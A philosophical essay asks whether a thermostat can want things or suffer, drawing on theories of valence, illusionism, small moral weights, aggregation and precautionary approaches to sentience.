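A goal can go unmet without anyone feeling frustrated. If somebody leaves a window open in winter, a room may stay at 15 °C however long the heating runs, and the thermostat's goal is unmet. A dead woman's wish to have her letters burned is also unmet if her family publishes them. For a set point to be more like a living creature's preference, the thermostat would at least have to want warmth and respond in some way to not getting it.

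*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett, 1993) proposes a stricter test for wanting. We may explain behaviour by wants only if doing so unites episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose an animal waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. We can fully describe this as a response to the chemical, without mentioning food. If the animal instead gets food in many ways, after many different sights and smells, the episodes are united by the fact that each offered, or seemed to offer, a way to get food.

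A thermostat is like the animal with one trigger, because its contact closes whenever the strip bends far enough. McCarthy pointed out that the three beliefs he ascribes to thermostats apply to ones with very different mechanisms, but Bennett requires variety in the behaviour of a single system. A device that passed his test might close the windows when there was a draught, order fuel when the tank was low, and start the heating early before a cold night. These actions have different triggers and involve different movements, and all they have in common is that they help keep the room warm.

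The device would also need to register failure. When McCarthy's house overheated, he found that a controller couldn't turn off the hot water because a valve was stuck. He saw no reason to say that the controller *knew* it couldn't. A more advanced system would detect the failure, report it and try something else. A calculator registers a failure of a sort when it displays an error for division by zero, but it doesn't work to maintain any condition.

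Bennett thinks that the origin of a want is irrelevant, and that what counts is how the creature would behave in various circumstances. On this view, the fact that a person chose a thermostat's set point doesn't affect whether the thermostat can want anything. That seems right, since a device that pursued warmth flexibly would be just as flexible if a person had chosen the temperature.

A set point becomes more like a preference when other goals depend on it or compete with it. We can satisfy the thermostat's set point in the cold room by lowering it to 15 °C, because nothing else in the thermostat depends on whether the room reaches 20 °C. Making a shivering man stop wanting to be warm would not help him, because the cold would still threaten his health and interfere with his other plans.

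### Valence in a cold room

Engineers could build a device with all these features, and its preferences could then be frustrated in a functional sense. Whether that frustration would be unpleasant for the device, or the cold room for an ordinary thermostat, depends on what unpleasantness is.

Some philosophers treat suffering as a felt quality that a burn, nausea and grief all share. On this account, a thermostat without experience can't suffer. If it had Chalmers's three simple experiences, all of them might be neutral, and if one were unpleasant, we couldn't tell which from the thermostat's workings.

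David Bain instead explains unpleasantness as a kind of evaluation. He argues that a pain is unpleasant because it represents a bodily disturbance as bad for the person who has it. The thermostat's strip may represent the room as cold, but the device works as well at 15 °C as at 20 °C, so it is hard to see how the cold could be bad for it. Getting too cold is bad for a lizard, by contrast, because the lizard becomes slow and easy to catch.

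Others think that unpleasant states are more like commands. Colin Klein compares a pain to an order, such as to keep weight off an injured ankle. Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward argue that an unpleasant experience commands its own reduction, in effect "less of me". This account fits a thermostat best, because the thermostat sends a command to the heater, which normally ends the "too cold" state.

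But the float in a toilet cistern works the same way, opening a valve until the rising water closes it again. Defenders of the command account needn't conclude that cisterns suffer, because they are trying to explain what makes an *experience* unpleasant and can deny that cisterns have experiences. They need another theory to determine which commands are experiences.

Many researchers connect pleasure and displeasure with learning. In a standard model, a learner compares the reward it receives, *r*, with the reward it expected, *V*. The difference, δ = *r* − *V*, is the prediction error, and the learner adjusts its expectation by a fraction of this error. Robb Rutledge and colleagues found in 2014 that people's moment-to-moment happiness in a gambling game depended less on their total winnings than on whether they had recently done better than expected.

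An ordinary thermostat has no prediction-error signal because it never changes its rules, but one that learned when to start the heating could have one. Its reward might be minus the number of degrees by which the room is too cold. If it predicts −1 but an open window makes the reward −4, the error is −3. Adjusting the prediction by half the error each time makes the next prediction −2.5 and the next two errors −1.5 and −0.75. The signal fades while the room stays just as cold. Some disappointments fade like this, but chronic pain often doesn't, so the signal can't be all there is to suffering.

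A learning signal may not be enough for suffering either. James Grau and colleagues found that after they cut a rat's spinal cord, the part below the cut could still learn to keep a leg raised to avoid shocks. Presumably the rat felt nothing in that leg. Someone who thinks one body can contain several subjects could reply that the lower spinal cord felt the shocks, but a learning signal alone wouldn't convince most people of this.

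### Illusionism and what matters

The felt-quality account and the others built on it assume that experiences exist, and are about what makes some of them unpleasant. Keith Frankish rejects that assumption and calls his position illusionism. When people attend to their own minds, they seem to find qualities that are private, indescribable and beyond physical explanation. Illusionists think that nothing has such qualities. On their view, a person in pain really is in a certain brain state, and does wince and want it to stop, but is wrong to think that the state also has a quality of this kind.

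The obvious objection is that anyone who seems to themselves to be in pain is in pain, so there is no room for an illusion. Frankish replies that this seeming is only the brain representing its own states, and doesn't require a further experience. People who are more certain of their own pain than of any theory are unlikely to accept this.

If illusionism is true, even an awake adult human has no experience as usually conceived, so the first premise of the regress argument is false on that conception. The processes in an injured person still differ vastly from those in a thermostat, and the question remains which of these processes matter, and why.

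In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik, who sides with Frankish, compares asking whether a machine is really conscious to asking whether a rock is really a table if people eat their picnic on it. Once we know the rock's shape and how people use it, he argues, there is nothing left to discover, and we only have to choose a definition. He proposes to define "conscious emotion" as the physical operations that he cares about morally, and he accepts that what he cares about is ultimately arbitrary.

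This makes the answer depend too much on the speaker. A man who stopped caring about mice could truthfully say, in his own sense of the words, that mice have no conscious emotions. Illusionists can instead hold that some processes matter whether or not anyone cares about them. But most people would explain why pain matters by pointing to how it feels, and François Kammerer has argued that illusionists have trouble replacing that explanation.

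The blog post *Complexity is a cop-out* asks whether leaving the windows open in winter would wrong a thermostat. Its writer leans towards illusionism and the view that satisfying preferences is what matters. The writer rejects the usual answer, that a thermostat is too simple for its preference to count, and argues, much as Chalmers did about consciousness, that complexity can't be what counts. Otherwise a Rube Goldberg machine, which does a trivial job in a complicated way, would deserve more concern than a plain machine. If the thermostat lacks some other property, we have to name it and explain why it matters.

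A property can be common to everyone we already care about without being the reason they matter. The post imagines Helmut, who has only ever met people with blue eyes and ignores the welfare of the first brown-eyed person he meets. He is wrong to do so because he has no reason to think that eye colour is what makes a person matter.

The post is right that this needs an explanation, and Dennett's water tank example suggests part of one. If the same mechanism could equally regulate a tank or a train, almost nothing determines what the thermostat wants except what somebody has connected it to. To satisfy a preference, we need to know what it is a preference for. On this view, the flexible behaviour Bennett describes matters because it gives a want a definite object. This would explain why a mouse's wants matter more than a thermostat's, but it doesn't show that the thermostat's don't matter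 at all.

### Small weights

In *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness*, Tomasik (2014) concludes that simple devices matter to some degree. He counts any lawlike physical change as a computation and attributes to each computation its own "flavor" of consciousness. But he doesn't think that simple things have minds like ours. While carrying flies outside in a plastic bag, he wondered whether this was what it felt like to be a proton pump, which moves particles across a cell membrane. He decided it was not, because a pump has none of the sights, effort and understanding that made up his experience.

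For human agony, he lists six operations that are probably involved. We can check them against the thermostat in the cold room:

| Operation in agony | Ordinary thermostat |
|---|---|
| Classifying a stimulus as bad | a minimal version, since it separates "too cold" from "OK" |
| Reacting against the stimulus | yes, it turns on the heater |
| Learning to avoid what led to it | no |
| Focusing attention on its source | no, it has nothing else to attend to |
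| Storing bad associations in memory | no |
| Trying to escape, even at a cost to other goals | no, it has no other goals |

Even on this generous reading, the thermostat has only two of the six. Tomasik would give such a system very little weight, and he says his concern for the particles in a rock is probably small enough to ignore. But he resists setting the weight at exactly zero. He sees no fundamental discontinuity in physics between brains and other things, so he thinks there should be none in how much we value them, though the value can fall very steeply.

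The conclusion doesn't follow, because a quantity can fall smoothly to zero and then stay there. In many countries, people pay no income tax on earnings below an allowance. Someone who earns one pound more than the allowance owes a few pence, so the tax doesn't jump, but everyone below the allowance owes nothing. As systems get simpler, their moral weight could likewise fall smoothly to zero and stay there.

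Tomasik also argues that everything resembles a conscious mind at least slightly. But resembling something doesn't mean sharing its abilities. A blank piece of paper resembles a banknote more than a brick does, but you can't buy anything with either. Tomasik discusses a similar objection from Augustine Lee, that a car can drive but its steering wheel doesn't drive even slightly. He accepts this as a reason for restraint, then relies on the view that we should define consciousness as broadly as our moral concern extends, which makes his position on thermostats depend mostly on what he cares about.

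### Ten billion thermostats

Tiny moral weights matter when the numbers are large. Suppose that leaving a thermostat in a cold room is one billionth as bad as leaving a person in one. Then leaving ten billion thermostats in the cold is as bad as leaving ten people there (10^10 × 10^−9 = 10). If we could either warm all the thermostats' rooms or rescue one person from the cold, we ought to warm the rooms.

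The billionth could instead be the probability that a thermostat suffers as much as a person would. The expected total is still ten, but thermostats of the same design presumably either all suffer or all don't. If we chose the thermostats, we would be abandoning a person for a one-in-a-billion chance of helping ten billion others. If the thermostats' chances of suffering were independent, the probability that at least one was suffering would be more than 99.99%.

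The total also depends on what we count. Tomasik attributes consciousness to the parts of a system, to the whole, and to the larger systems that contain it. A thermostat's ten-gram metal strip has about 10^23 atoms, so if each atom had a weight of 10^−20, the strip's atoms would together count as much as about 1,000 people. He could avoid this by giving atoms even smaller weights, but physics provides no basis for choosing them.

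One solution is to give thermostats zero weight. As the tax example shows, this needn't involve an arbitrary jump, and we could justify it by something thermostats lack completely, such as any ability to learn. But it would be a mistake to give zero *probability* to their suffering. Evidence changes a probability by multiplying the odds, so no evidence could raise a probability that started at zero.

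Another option is to ignore very small probabilities. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon suggested treating anything less likely than about one in ten thousand as if it wouldn't happen, since a healthy man of 56 doesn't worry about dying within the day. This rule excludes thermostats with a one-in-a-billion chance of suffering, however many there are. But the result depends on whether we apply the rule to each thermostat or to the whole group. If their chances were independent, each one's chance would fall below Buffon's limit, but with enough thermostats at least one would almost certainly suffer. Ignoring small probabilities also doesn't help if thermostats definitely matter to a tiny degree.

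To keep ten billion thermostats from outweighing one person, we would have to reject adding their losses together. T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician receiving painful shocks in a television station during a football match. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast for a great many viewers. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many viewers there are, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his. By the same reasoning, we should put the person before the thermostats, provided that each thermostat's loss is as trivial as its weight suggests.

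### How much evidence to require

Birch avoids these calculations in *The Edge of Sentience* because he doubts that anyone can estimate a numerical probability of sentience well enough to base policy on it. He instead classes some systems, including octopuses, crabs and insects, as "sentience candidates". A system qualifies if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for us to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions.

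A thermostat doesn't meet Birch's standard. The main argument that it has any experience is Chalmers's unrestricted principle, which concerns consciousness and implies nothing about whether the experience would feel good or bad. We also couldn't design a precaution, because we don't know whether a thermostat would be better off warm, cold or switched off. The standard is sensible for making policy, but failing it doesn't show that thermostats can't suffer, because a very simple system that suffered without behaving in any way we could recognise as suffering would fail it too.

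Jeff Sebo is more willing to consider remote possibilities. In *The Moral Circle* (2025), he argues that people have often excluded other beings from moral concern too readily, especially when it was convenient, and should therefore distrust their confidence about who doesn't matter. He and Robert Long proposed in 2023, when writing about AI systems, that any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious should get at least some consideration, with one in a thousand as an illustrative threshold. This means taking the being's possible interests into account when deciding what to do, but not necessarily treating it equally.

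The case for caution is strong for animals, whose behaviour and nervous systems are often much like ours. It is weaker for thermostats, because people have also made the opposite mistake of seeing minds where there are none. McCarthy recalls that people once explained lightning by what gods or spirits wanted, and that lightning rods took a century to fully replace prayer as a way of protecting churches.

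Whether thermostats pass Sebo and Long's test also depends heavily on guesses. If someone gives thermostats a 1% chance of having experience, thermostats pass easily. But if the test is for sentience, and the same person thinks there is only a 5% chance that a conscious thermostat's experiences would feel good or bad, the probability is 0.01 × 0.05, or one in 2,000, and thermostats fail. If the second guess were 10%, the probability would be one in 1,000, which just meets the threshold, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish 5% from 10%.

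Even if thermostats deserve consideration, we may not know how to benefit them. Tomasik raises this problem for rocks: it isn't clear whether smashing them would make their experiences better or worse. If a cold room is equally likely to be pleasant or unpleasant for a thermostat, and to the same degree, the expected benefit of closing the window is zero, even for ten billion thermostats. Someone who favours the command account might think the cold is slightly more likely to be bad, say 51% against 49%. The ten billion thermostats would then count for 10 × (0.51 − 0.49), or 0.2 of a person, so we should rescue the person after all.
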